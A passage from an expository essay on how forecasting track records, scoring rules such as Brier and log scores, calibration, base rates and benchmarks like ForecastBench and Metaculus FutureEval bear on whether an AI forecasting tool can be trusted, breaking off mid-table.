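# Forecasting track records as evidence that an AI tool can be trusted

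## What a forecasting record is and why it is offered as evidence of reliability

A forecasting record is the full set of dated probability forecasts a person or system has made, with the outcome of each question and a score. Companies that sell AI tools for thinking about public questions (elections, wars, prices, the effects of a policy) increasingly offer such a record as a reason to trust the tool. The reasoning is that if the tool's past probabilities matched what happened, its next answer deserves some belief.

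In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a startup founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on events. Another founder reported beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believed both. But profit is only a rough measure of accuracy, because it also depends on the size and timing of the bets, and founders whose AIs lost money have less reason to talk about it. A proper record lists every forecast so that outsiders can check them all.

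### What goes into a record

Each entry in a forecasting record starts with a question and its resolution criteria, the rules for deciding later whether the answer was yes or no. In early 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus had AI systems forecast whether OpenAI would file form S-1, the first registration document for a US stock-market listing, before March 15. Naming a document and a date leaves little room for dispute, far less than asking "Will OpenAI go public soon?" The forecaster answers with a probability, and after the deadline somebody checks the facts and issues a ruling, called the resolution. A scoring rule then turns the probability and the outcome into a number. A common choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the two, with yes counting as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

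Many questions also have a crowd forecast, which may be the average or median of many people's probabilities, or a market price. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) explain in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* that if a contract pays $1 when an event happens and trades at 60 cents, the traders collectively put the event's probability at 60%. A crowd forecast is a useful benchmark, but an AI tool can also look it up and copy it.

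An AI's forecasting score rarely comes from a language model (a system that produces text after training on vast amounts of it) alone. Developers add a scaffold of prompts, search tools, code and some way of combining several answers. Metaculus keeps its own bots deliberately simple. A search service supplies news, and a single prompt has the model write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to a no and one that leads to a yes, before giving a percentage. GreeneiBot2, the bot that won the spring 2026 tournament, is more elaborate. Its maker says it runs several research services in parallel, takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question, and combines repeated runs. Metaculus' *FutureEval* puts the value of good scaffolding at around nine months of progress in the underlying models, so a record applies to the model and scaffold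 together, even when it is listed under the model's name.

In a live test, the tool forecasts events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. In a backtest, it forecasts events that are already over, with its information cut off at some earlier date. Backtests are faster because nobody has to wait for the events to happen, but their results are reliable only if the tool has no information from after the cut-off. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out that evaluators usually only estimate where a model's training data end, that later rounds of training can add newer facts, and that developers have a financial incentive to get good scores.

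### Why a score persuades

The main attraction of forecasting as a test of AI is that an evaluator can grade a forecast by waiting and looking up what happened. She doesn't have to be cleverer than the tool, or even able to follow its reasoning. She could grade a forecast about the Syrian civil war this way without the knowledge of the war she would need to grade an essay on it. Metaculus calls prediction "one of the few ways to evaluate reasoning against reality". It also presents its benchmark as a guide to how much to trust an AI's judgment that a risk is too improbable to worry about.

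Fluent prose does not improve a forecaster's score. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, observes that experts and language models are both good at justifying themselves plausibly, and that the outcome of a forecast gives readers new evidence about the justification. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, explain how people can avoid being proved wrong in ordinary argument. A pundit who writes that something "might happen" could mean 10% or 90%. If it doesn't happen, he can reply that it almost did, or that it will yet. If he has given a probability and a date, neither reply changes his score.

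Alexander tried one of these tools himself, asking a forecasting system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. For $8, it gave him an answer of 7% in five minutes, with an explanation and 212 sources. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster, someone with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, gave 5 to 10%. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but all three may rely on the same published facts, and nobody can score any of them before 2040. Many of the questions users want help with will also resolve too late for them to check the forecast before using it, so they have to judge a tool by its record on questions that resolve sooner.

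### The human precedent

The practice grew out of research on people. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, and he began to collect predictions he could check against events. His results, published in 2005, covered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. In Harford's summary, the experts did barely better than random guessing, and Tetlock and colleagues report that they had difficulty outperforming even simple statistical models. Tetlock and colleagues also caution that the experts had little incentive to do their best, since Tetlock had to promise them anonymity and nobody won or lost in public.

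From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, funded five university groups to compete at forecasting hundreds of geopolitical events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea. Forecasts were scored using the Brier score. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won in all four years. According to Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organisers avoided trivial or hopeless questions by choosing ones for which a reasonable probability would lie between 10% and 90%.

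The word "superforecaster", which AI companies now borrow, comes from this project. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports that superforecasters were chosen solely by their rank at the end of a season, which lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions. After the first season, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues placed the 60 best performers, roughly the top 2%, in five teams of twelve (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014).

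As a group, these people did not slide back towards the average in the second season, as they should have if luck had put them on top. Mellers and colleagues use a Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. Halved to match the version above, the superforecasters' average was 0.125 for forecasts made in a question's first week and 0.035 for those made in its last, compared with 0.23 and 0.13 for untrained people working alone. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, a later article on the same project, reports that the group did not regress to the mean in two consecutive years, over hundreds of questions. Looking beyond the elite, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants on 199 events and found skill "surprisingly consistent over time".

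Individuals were less steady than the group. Kokotajlo gives a correlation of 0.65 between one year's performance and the next across all forecasters. He also reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from year to year, with some regression to the mean. That share is higher than expected, because if yearly performance followed a bell curve with a correlation of 0.65, only about a quarter of the top 2% would reach the top 2% again. The elite teams probably explain part of the difference. The project improved the superforecasters' working conditions while retesting them, and Mellers and colleagues think that working together made their skills grow faster.

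The superforecaster precedent is good evidence that a long record predicts later accuracy on similar questions, but weaker evidence of how strongly it does. The precedent also came with conditions that a company's record may lack. An outside agency chose the questions, and the superforecasters earned their rank against many rivals under the same rules.

### Two public records of AI forecasts

ForecastBench is an ongoing live test from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. Its software updates a bank of questions every night and draws a new set from it every two weeks. Each set has 500 standard questions, half from markets and half from datasets, and another 500 that each pair two standard questions (ForecastBench, 2025). The market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The software creates the dataset questions by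 filling in templates from public data series. One such question is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. In the original design, forecasters made eight forecasts for each dataset question, at horizons from seven days to ten years.

AI developers received the questions only 24 hours before their forecasts were due, which left little time to game the test. Each market question came with a "freeze value", the crowd forecast on the day the organisers built the question set. While a market question was still open, Karger and colleagues scored each forecast by its squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast, reasoning that crowd forecasts tend towards the truth as the resolution date approaches.

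ForecastBench's human baseline rests on less data than its AI scores. In mid-2024, 39 superforecasters spent nine days on 200 of the standard questions. Each first answered 20 questions alone and then saw the others' forecasts and reasons. Questions drew eight forecasts on average, and some drew only three. The median forecast earned a mean Brier score of 0.096. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* stresses that this was a one-time engagement. Current AI systems answer different questions, so ForecastBench statistically adjusts the scores for difficulty. It publishes the adjusted scores as a Brier Index, on which, as Epoch AI explains, 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. The overall score is a plain average of the market and dataset scores, so a small number of market questions makes up half of the superforecasters' result. *The copier line*, an analysis of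 the benchmark's code, counts 57 resolved market questions for them and 521 dataset questions.

Metaculus avoids the stale comparison in its benchmark, FutureEval, by testing people and machines on the same questions at the same time. It holds the main tournament three times a year, with $50,000 in prizes each season for bot developers. Metaculus reports that 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions in spring 2026. Ten hand-picked "Pro" forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the organisers hid their forecasts so that bots couldn't copy them. When the series began in July 2024, Metaculus kept each question open for 24 hours and counted only the last forecast, so that nobody could gain an advantage by returning later with fresher news. Forecasters receive peer scores, which measure each of them against the others on the same question. A separate leaderboard runs the major models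 with one fixed prompt, so that differences between scaffolds don't affect the comparison.

ForecastBench has far more questions than FutureEval, but its human baseline is ageing. FutureEval renews its human baseline every season, but on only about 100 questions, so the Pros' narrow win in spring 2026 was well within the margin of error.

### From a score to a reason for trust

Now take an invented tool. Its maker sells it as an aid to reasoning about public questions and reports a mean Brier score of 0.09 on 300 resolved yes/no questions. The number looks good. It is far below 0.25, and a shade better than the 0.096 of ForecastBench's superforecasters. But the superforecasters of the Good Judgment Project scored 0.125 or 0.035 depending on whether they forecast in a question's first week or its last, so a bare 0.09 doesn't place the tool above or below anybody. To get from the maker's number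 to trust in the tool, a buyer has to accept eight claims:

1. The score measures accuracy. It rewards honest probabilities, and the comparison allows for how hard the questions were.
2. The maker did not select the 300 questions, or drop any of them, after seeing how the tool did.
3. The answers were out of the tool's reach. Either the events still lay in the future, or no trace of the outcomes got past the cut-off.
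4. The information is the tool's own, and did not come from a market price or someone else's forecast.
5. Luck does not explain the result. Three hundred questions sounds like plenty, but they count for less if many of them turn on the same election.
6. The tool on sale is the tool that made the forecasts, with the same model, prompts and search.
7. The outcomes are sound. Whoever resolved the questions ruled correctly, and the forecasts did not themselves push events one way or the other.
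8. The skill carries over to the buyer's purpose. That may be a forecast for 2040, or an explanation of why something happened, or advice on a policy, where no date will ever settle who was right.

These claims can fail in different ways. If the answers leaked, 0.09 doesn't measure forecasting. If the tool copied the market, 0.09 may be a correct score, but the buyer is paying for a number anyone can find on a website. If the maker has since swapped the model, the score is correct but describes a product no longer on sale. Asking the maker to prove that the arithmetic is right would not reveal any of these problems.

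## Choosing a score that rewards honest probabilities

Developers tune their tools to the score they plan to publish, so if the scoring rule rewards exaggeration, they will sell a tool that exaggerates. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) described how weather forecasters are tempted into "playing the system", because predicting how a forecast will affect the score is often easier than predicting the weather. He proposed a score that forecasters cannot improve, on average, by stating probabilities they don't believe. Statisticians now call such a score proper.

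### One forecast, two scores

Suppose the invented tool gives a 70% probability that a central bank will cut interest rates by a certain date. The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the bank cuts rates by then and 0 if it doesn't. The tool scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the bank cuts and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the tool gave to what happened. If the tool gave a 70% chance that the bank would cut, it scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the bank cuts and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it doesn't. Higher is better, and zero is perfect. Some authors flip the sign so that lower is better.

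Brier's original formula is the 0-to-2 version that Mellers and colleagues used for the superforecasters. It adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which gives double the modern score. The ten rain forecasts in his paper scored 0.19, or 0.095 on the modern scale. If the tool's maker used the original formula, the tool's score of 0.09 is 0.045 on the modern scale.

Both rules are widely used. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses a logarithmic score. ProphetArena's AI leaderboard uses the Brier score by default, according to its *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets*.

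### Why honesty gives the best expected score

Suppose an event has probability q, and the forecaster reports p. With probability q the event happens and she scores (1 − p)². Otherwise she scores p². Her expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not contain p, so her report affects only (p − q)², which is zero when she reports q and positive otherwise. If q is 70%, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21. Reporting either 50% or 90% raises it to 0.25.

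For the log score, the expected loss from reporting p instead of q is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This quantity is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is also zero at p = q and positive everywhere else. This is because the slope of the expected log score as p rises, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above it, so the expected score is highest at p = q. Reporting 90% when the true probability is 70% lowers the expected score by about 0.15.

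Plain accuracy lacks this property. It counts every forecast of 50% or more as a "yes" and measures the share of correct answers. If q is 70%, a tool that says 51% and a tool that says 99% both have an expected accuracy of 70%. An honest forecast gets the best possible expected score, but so does any other forecast on the same side of 50%, so Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, class this kind of score as proper but not strictly proper. A developer who cares only about accuracy could therefore report 99% whenever the tool leans towards yes, without lowering its score. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, would keep accuracy as a sanity check but never use it as the main measure on yes/no questions.

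The absolute error, |p − y|, is worse, because it rewards exaggeration. When q is 70%, an honest report has an expected error of 0.42, while a report of 100% has an expected error of only 0.30. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define ForecastBench's Brier Index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. On a single question, the square root turns the Brier score back into the absolute error, so nobody should use the index to reward forecasts one at a time. It is harmless when applied to a mean over hundreds of questions, because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the mean does. The maker's Brier score of 0.09 becomes an index of 70%.

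### What the choice between the two rules changes

The two rules differ most when something happens that the forecaster had all but ruled out. These are the scores for an event that did happen:

| Forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.810 | −2.30 |
| 1% | 0.980 | −4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | −6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | minus infinity |

When an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a barely better Brier score than one who gave it 0.1%. Under the log score, that difference is as large as the one between 1% and 10%. A single 0% forecast for something that happens ruins a forecaster's average log score, as Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains, and no number of good forecasts can make up for it.

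The same holds for expected scores. If an event has a true probability of 1% and the tool forecasts 0.1%, the error adds 0.000081 to the expected Brier penalty, as much as forecasting 50.9% for a coin toss. It adds 0.014 to the expected log penalty, about as much as forecasting 58% for the coin toss.

Two very different tools could earn the maker's mean Brier score of 0.09. One answers all 300 questions with 0% or 100% and is wrong 27 times. The other always says 10% or 90% and is on the wrong side 30 times, as often as its probabilities imply. The second tool's mean log score is −0.33, and the first tool's is minus infinity. With only 26 mistakes, the first tool would have the better Brier score but still the worse log score. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so collecting more questions would not settle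 which tool is better.

The right scoring rule for a buyer depends on the decisions she faces. A town might evacuate at a 1% chance that a dam will fail, while a resident might carry an umbrella only at a 40% chance of rain. Gneiting and Raftery, building on work by Mark Schervish, describe a proper score for yes/no questions as a weighted sum of losses over all such thresholds. The Brier score weights every threshold equally. The log score weights a threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), which is about 25 times heavier at 1% than at 50%. Metaculus prefers log scores for a similar reason, since one of its main aims is to forecast consequential events in the tails. A Brier score alone is not enough for a tool that people will consult about wars and pandemics.

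The rules also differ in how they score questions with several possible answers. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes a tournament at the University of York in which entrants give probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss in football matches. Suppose two entrants both give a win 50%, but one splits the rest evenly between a draw and a loss while the other puts it all on a loss. If the team wins, their log scores are equal, because only the probability of the actual result counts. On Brier's original formula, the first entrant scores 0.375 and the second 0.5.

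### Numeric questions

Some questions ask for a number, such as next year's inflation rate, and a good answer is a whole probability distribution. The usual counterpart of the Brier score here is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. To compute it, an evaluator takes every possible threshold x, treats "will inflation be at most x?" as a yes/no question, and adds up the Brier scores:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

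F(x) is the forecast probability that the value will be at most x. The other term is 1 if the actual value y was at most x, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the tool gives equal chances to inflation of exactly 2% and exactly 4%, and inflation turns out to be 3%. For every threshold between 2% and 4%, the tool gave a 50% chance that inflation would fall below it, for a Brier penalty of 0.25. Over the two percentage points, these penalties add up to a CRPS of 0.5 points. For a single-number forecast, the CRPS is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so a forecast of 4% would have had a CRPS of 1 point. Gneiting and Raftery value this property because it puts single-number forecasts and full distributions on one scale.

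A log score can also be used for numeric questions, based on the height of the forecast's probability curve at the actual value. It gives no credit for probability placed close to that value. A machine-learning challenge in 2005 also revealed a loophole. When the true values can only come from a limited list, entrants can improve their scores by putting artificially tall spikes on the listed values.

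### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A mean Brier score mixes the forecaster's abilities with the nature of the questions. The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated them in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). In the notation of Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, the result is

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

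Calculating the terms involves grouping the forecasts by stated probability, then comparing each group's probability with the share of its events that happened.

- Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share that happened. It measures calibration error, so despite its name, lower is better.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share. It is high when the forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones.
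- Uncertainty is the overall share times one minus itself, and depends only on the questions.

The averages weight each group by its number of forecasts. Suppose the maker hands over its 300 forecasts, and the tool turns out to have used just three probabilities:

| Forecast | Questions | Events that happened | Share | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 160 | 8 | 5% | 0.0013 | 0.0653 |
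| 50% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 0.0003 | 0.0030 |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 90% | 0 | 0.0833 |
| All | 300 | 120 | 40% | 0.0017 | 0.1517 |

Uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.0017 − 0.1517 + 0.24, which gives the advertised 0.09 (the totals come from unrounded figures). Siegert shows how to read these terms as differences between scores. If the tool had replaced each probability with the share of events that happened in its group, its score would have improved by the reliability term, from 0.09 to 0.088. That corrected tool beats a forecaster who says 40% every time by the resolution term. Almost all of the tool's merit therefore comes from sorting likely events from unlikely ones. Some of that sorting may have been easy, which only a comparison with other forecasters would show.

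Zhu and Ebert explain in training material on weather forecasts that a statistical correction can fix miscalibration but cannot improve resolution. Brier had earlier found miscalibration in a set of 85 rain forecasts, where it rained after only about half of those that gave a chance of 80% or more. He advised adjusting the scale.

The decomposition needs care with small samples. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that terms computed from a sample overstate how good the score could become after recalibration. In the extreme case where a tool never states the same probability twice, every group holds one question, its share is 0 or 1, and the resolution looks perfect even if the forecasts are uninformative. Analysts avoid this by binning nearby probabilities, but Siegert notes that the three terms then generally don't add up to the original Brier score.

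### Why calibration is a weak credential

A calibration chart plots stated probabilities against observed frequencies, but forecasters of different skill can both fall on its diagonal. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives an example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, so both have good reliability, but the second has no resolution because its forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. The first forecaster's Brier score is 0 and the second's is 0.25.

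A better-informed forecaster can even score worse on calibration. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, with a separate question about each man's chance of becoming pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, because one in a hundred is elected. A forecaster who knows more gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the other 95. Her calibration is worse because one of her five 10% forecasts came true, a rate of 20%, and none of her 0.5% forecasts did.

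Proper scores correctly rank her above the forecaster who treats all cardinals alike. Her mean Brier score is 0.0085, against 0.0099 for the other forecaster, and her mean log score is −0.032, against −0.056. Some of her apparent miscalibration comes from having only five forecasts in a group, and might disappear over many conclaves. The rain example doesn't have that weakness, because the forecaster who says 50% every day stays calibrated over any number of days without the forecasts becoming useful.

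Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can make her stated probabilities match the observed frequencies as closely as she likes in the long run, whatever the weather does. They treat forecasting as a game against Nature. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature can win by making it rain whenever the rule gives a chance of rain below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. The forecaster avoids this by randomising her forecasts, so that Nature cannot know the exact forecast in advance.

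*A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) gives a version of the strategy that is short enough to follow by hand. The forecaster divides the range from 0 to 100% into ten bins and always forecasts the midpoint of one of them, such as 5%, 15% or 25%. Before each day, the forecaster checks how often it has rained after each of these forecasts.

1. If some bin's rain frequency lies inside the bin, forecast its midpoint. A bin not used so far also qualifies.
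2. Otherwise, find two neighbouring bins where the lower one has had too much rain and the upper one too little. Say it has rained on more than 40% of the days with a 35% forecast and on fewer than 40% of the days with a 45% forecast. Choose between 35% and 45% at random.

Such a pair always exists when step 1 fails. The bottom bin can't have had too little rain and the top bin can't have had too much, so somewhere between them the error must switch from too much rain to too little.

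If the two bins' errors are equally large when weighted by how often the forecaster has used each bin, she tosses a fair coin to choose between them. If it then rains, she has either reduced the shortage of rain in the 45% bin or added to the surplus in the 35% bin, with equal chances. If it stays dry, she has either added to the shortage or reduced the surplus, again with equal chances. When the errors are unequal, she picks the bin with the larger error less often, so that the expected gains and losses still cancel. No pattern of weather can systematically increase the errors, and each new day counts for less in the running averages, so the excess errors shrink towards zero. With more and narrower bins, the forecasts can get as close to perfect calibration as anyone wants. Foster observes that the random choice affects only the last digit of the forecast. The forecaster never uses any evidence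 about the coming weather beyond the record of past days.

Changing the test would not expose her either. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that a calibrated procedure stays calibrated under every bounded proper score. This does not cover the log score, because its penalties have no limit.

An AI company is unlikely to use this strategy, but it has a simpler way to improve its chart. Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* shows that a tool can, in the long run, remove the calibration error from its Brier score by replacing each forecast with the frequency of the event on earlier occasions when it made the same forecast. If rain has followed 40% of the tool's "70%" forecasts, the tool would print 40% the next time it was about to say 70%. This improves the forecasts for the user, but it requires only a few lines of code and no new knowledge of the world.

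Calibration is still useful because it protects people who act on forecasts, as Foster and Hart show in their later paper. Someone who takes every "70%" at face value will not find afterwards that another fixed course of action would have served her much better on those occasions. But a calibrated forecast of "50%" every day gives her that protection without helping her decide when to take an umbrella. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

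### Hedging

The meteorologist Laurie Wilson uses "hedging" to mean giving a forecast that differs from the forecaster's true belief. In everyday speech, the word means avoiding commitment. Under Wilson's definition, a forecaster who is 70% sure hedges by answering a flat "yes", but not by saying 70%.

A proper score penalizes a tool for moving its forecasts towards 50% to be safe. If the evidence supports 90% and the tool forecasts 70%, the proof above shows that its expected score worsens by (0.7 − 0.9)² = 0.04 per question. If it did this on every question, its expected average would worsen from 0.09 to 0.13. The score doesn't show whether forecasts are uninformative because the tool hedged or because it lacked knowledge, but a buyer has little reason to care which. The proof assumes that the forecaster is trying to get the best average score, that the rulings are correct, and that the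 forecast doesn't affect the event. A prize for first place can reward overconfidence, and Paleka and colleagues show that wrong rulings can reward staying away from 0% and 100% under the log score.

Vague statements such as "it might happen" can't be scored. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) excludes commentary without a scorable forecast for this reason. A maker that wants to include such statements in a record might assign them numbers later, which is worse than leaving them out. If it reads "might happen" as 80% when the event happened and as 20% when it didn't, every vague statement gets a Brier score of 0.04, less than half the tool's 0.09, even though the tool predicted nothing. The only way to prevent this is to require a number at the time of the forecast.

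A forecast can't be scored reliably if the event it predicts is loosely defined. Suppose the tool gives an 80% probability to "an escalation of the fighting" and two soldiers then die in a border skirmish. The tool's maker could defend either counting the deaths as an escalation or not counting them, and its choice decides whether the tool scores 0.04 or 0.64. No scoring rule can correct for this, because the proof that a rule rewards honest probabilities takes the outcome as given. Only resolution criteria fixed in advance can prevent it.

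When forecasts change over time, the maker can also choose which one to score. A tool may give 60% in January, 85% in March and 97% the night before the event, and a maker who chooses afterwards will choose the 97%. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over time to encourage updating, and considers one-off scoring suitable for events where everyone forecasts at once. Either rule works if the maker adopts it before the questions open. To check the 0.09, a buyer needs the wording and deadline of all 300 questions, every probability with its date, and the rule that determined which probabilities counted.

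## Comparing scores earned on questions of unequal difficulty

A Brier score of 0.09 takes no insight if the questions are easy enough. Suppose every event in a set has a 10% chance of happening, and a forecaster who knows only this answers 10% each time. Her expected score is q(1 − q), the part of the expected Brier score that no report can reduce, and 0.1 × 0.9 is 0.09. In general, a forecaster who knows only the base rate b, the frequency with which events of that kind happen, expects to score b(1 − b):

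| Base rate | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 5% | 0.048 |
| 3% | 0.029 |
| 1% | 0.010 |

A maker can improve its average score by adding questions about unlikely events. Skill also makes little difference to the score on these questions. A forecaster who foresaw every 1% event with certainty would gain only 0.01 per question over someone who always says 1%. On evenly balanced questions, a forecaster gains just as much by telling 60% chances from 40% chances, which takes far less skill.

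Paleka and colleagues consider 100 questions, 50 with a base rate of 50% and 50 about rare events with a base rate of 5%. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but knows only the base rate for the other questions, so she averages 0.125. A second forecaster knows only the base rate for the rare events but has cut her score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15. She averages about 0.1, which is the better score because lower is better. If the rare events were pandemics and bank runs, a buyer might well prefer the first forecaster.

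The log score would put the two forecasters much closer together. Say the second gets her 0.15 by answering 82% or 18% and being right 82% of the time. Her log score then improves by 0.22 on each coin-flip question, while the first forecaster's improves by 0.20 on each rare-event question.

### The tool's 300 questions

An earlier example assumed that 120 of the invented tool's 300 events happened. Suppose instead that 200 of the questions are about rare events with a base rate of 3%, and the other 100 are coin flips. A forecaster who knew only the base rates would expect to score

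(200 × 0.0291 + 100 × 0.25) / 300 = 0.103.

The maker's 0.09 is an improvement of 0.013. The tool could have achieved it by assigning 3% to every rare event and 70% or 30% to every coin flip, if the side it rated more likely came up 70% of the time. The same tool would score 0.15 on 200 coin flips and 100 rare events. A tool that instead foresaw all the rare events and assigned 50% to everything else would score 0.083 on the original mix. A buyer can't tell from the average which of these tools she is getting.

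Comparing scores earned on questions of unequal difficulty also gives an AI tool's maker a reason to avoid hard questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) proves that a forecaster with a Brier score of p(1 − p) should skip any question whose true probability lies between p and 1 − p. This holds even if she knows that probability exactly, because an honest answer would on average make her score worse. For a score of 0.09, p is 10%, so the maker would do best to avoid all questions with probabilities between 10% and 90%, which are the questions the organisers of the Good Judgment Project looked for.

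### Skill scores and the choice of reference

A skill score measures how much of a reference forecaster's error the tool has removed:

skill score = 1 − (tool's Brier score / reference's Brier score).

A perfect tool has a skill score of 1, and a tool that only matches the reference has a score of 0. With the base rates as the reference, the invented tool's skill score is 1 − 0.09/0.103, or about 0.12.

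A weakness of skill scores is that the tool's maker can choose the reference forecaster. The tool scores 0.64 against a forecaster who always says 50%, but 0.41 against one who always says 18.7%, the overall expected share of events. Both scores are correct, and the maker would presumably advertise the higher one. Researchers use the 50% reference too. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, credit superforecasters with 68% of the possible improvement over always answering 50%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with 60%. This compares the two fairly, but it doesn't show how much of either figure comes from base rates.

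Metaculus's "baseline score" has the same limitation. It is 100 × (log₂ p + 1), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a probability of 50% scores 0 and 100% scores 100. A forecaster who knows only the base rate will average 0 points on coin flips and about 81 on events that happen 3% of the time.

A buyer who insists on base rates still has to decide how to calculate them. The base rate of a coup, for example, depends on whether she counts all countries or only those that have had one recently. Her choice can greatly change the tool's skill score. If the tool's 200 rare events really had a base rate of 1%, base rates alone would score 0.09 and the tool's skill score would be zero.

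She should also score the base-rate forecaster on the outcomes that occurred. If each of the 200 rare events has a 3% chance of happening, six should happen on average. If only three did, the base-rate forecaster would score 0.093, and the tool's skill score would fall from 0.12 to 0.04.

### When the true probabilities are known

An evaluator who knew each event's true probability q could subtract q(1 − q), leaving only the forecaster's own error. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) make this possible in *ForecastBench-Sim* by asking language models to forecast events in simulated worlds. In one of these worlds, a city in the open-source version of SimCity, they pause the simulation, give the model a written report on the city, and ask what will happen over the next few years. They then run the city forward 1,000 times from the same point with different random numbers. The share of runs in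 which an event happens closely estimates q, so they can score a forecast f by (f − q)².

Scores on different sets of questions are hard to compare. On questions about the strategy game FreeCiv with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, none of the 24 models beat a constant answer of 50%. Nine models beat it on the full set of 1,100 yes/no questions, which includes many rare events, because 50% is a poor forecast for a rare event.

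The simulations also show that an AI can lose points on easy questions. In the city game, every model overestimated rare events. The models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30% for events with an average probability of 1.5%. If the invented tool gave 15% to its 3% events, it would lose three-quarters of its lead over the base rates. Lee and colleagues mostly ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings, so the models might do better at higher ones.

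### Scoring against other forecasters

Real events happen only once, so evaluators often judge a question's difficulty by how other people did on it. Metaculus' peer score does this with log scores:

peer score = 100 × (ln p − average of ln p among all other forecasters),

where p is again the probability that each forecaster gave to what happened. If everyone was nearly certain of the right answer, everyone's peer score is close to zero. On any one question, the peer scores add up to zero.

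Suppose the tool gives a 70% chance to an interest-rate cut, and the bank cuts. If its two rivals gave 50% and 60%, its peer score is +25. If they gave 80% and 90%, it is −19. The tool's forecast is the same in both cases, so its maker can get a better peer score by entering tournaments with weaker forecasters. Calculating a peer score also requires other forecasters to answer the same questions over the same period.

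A tool can earn a positive peer score by beating the average forecaster and still score below the crowd forecast. Metaculus explains that its Community Prediction, a median of the forecasts on a question, itself has a positive peer score because it is less noisy than most of those forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus' leaderboard of AI models instead sets zero at the skill of GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

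An older method, used in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), takes each forecaster's Brier score on a question, subtracts the average score for that question, and divides by the standard deviation. This is meant to keep people from ranking higher just because they chose easy questions. The result still depends on who else answered. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences on questions where everyone nearly agreed.

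The choice of rival can reverse a ranking. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, attributes 62% of the variance in performance to question difficulty, and so compares a forecasting agent called BLF with other systems only on questions they share. Two of these systems, Grok 4.20 and Foresight-32B, had each answered a different set of 100 ForecastBench market questions:

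| Market questions, Brier Index | Grok 4.20 | Foresight-32B |
|---|---|---|
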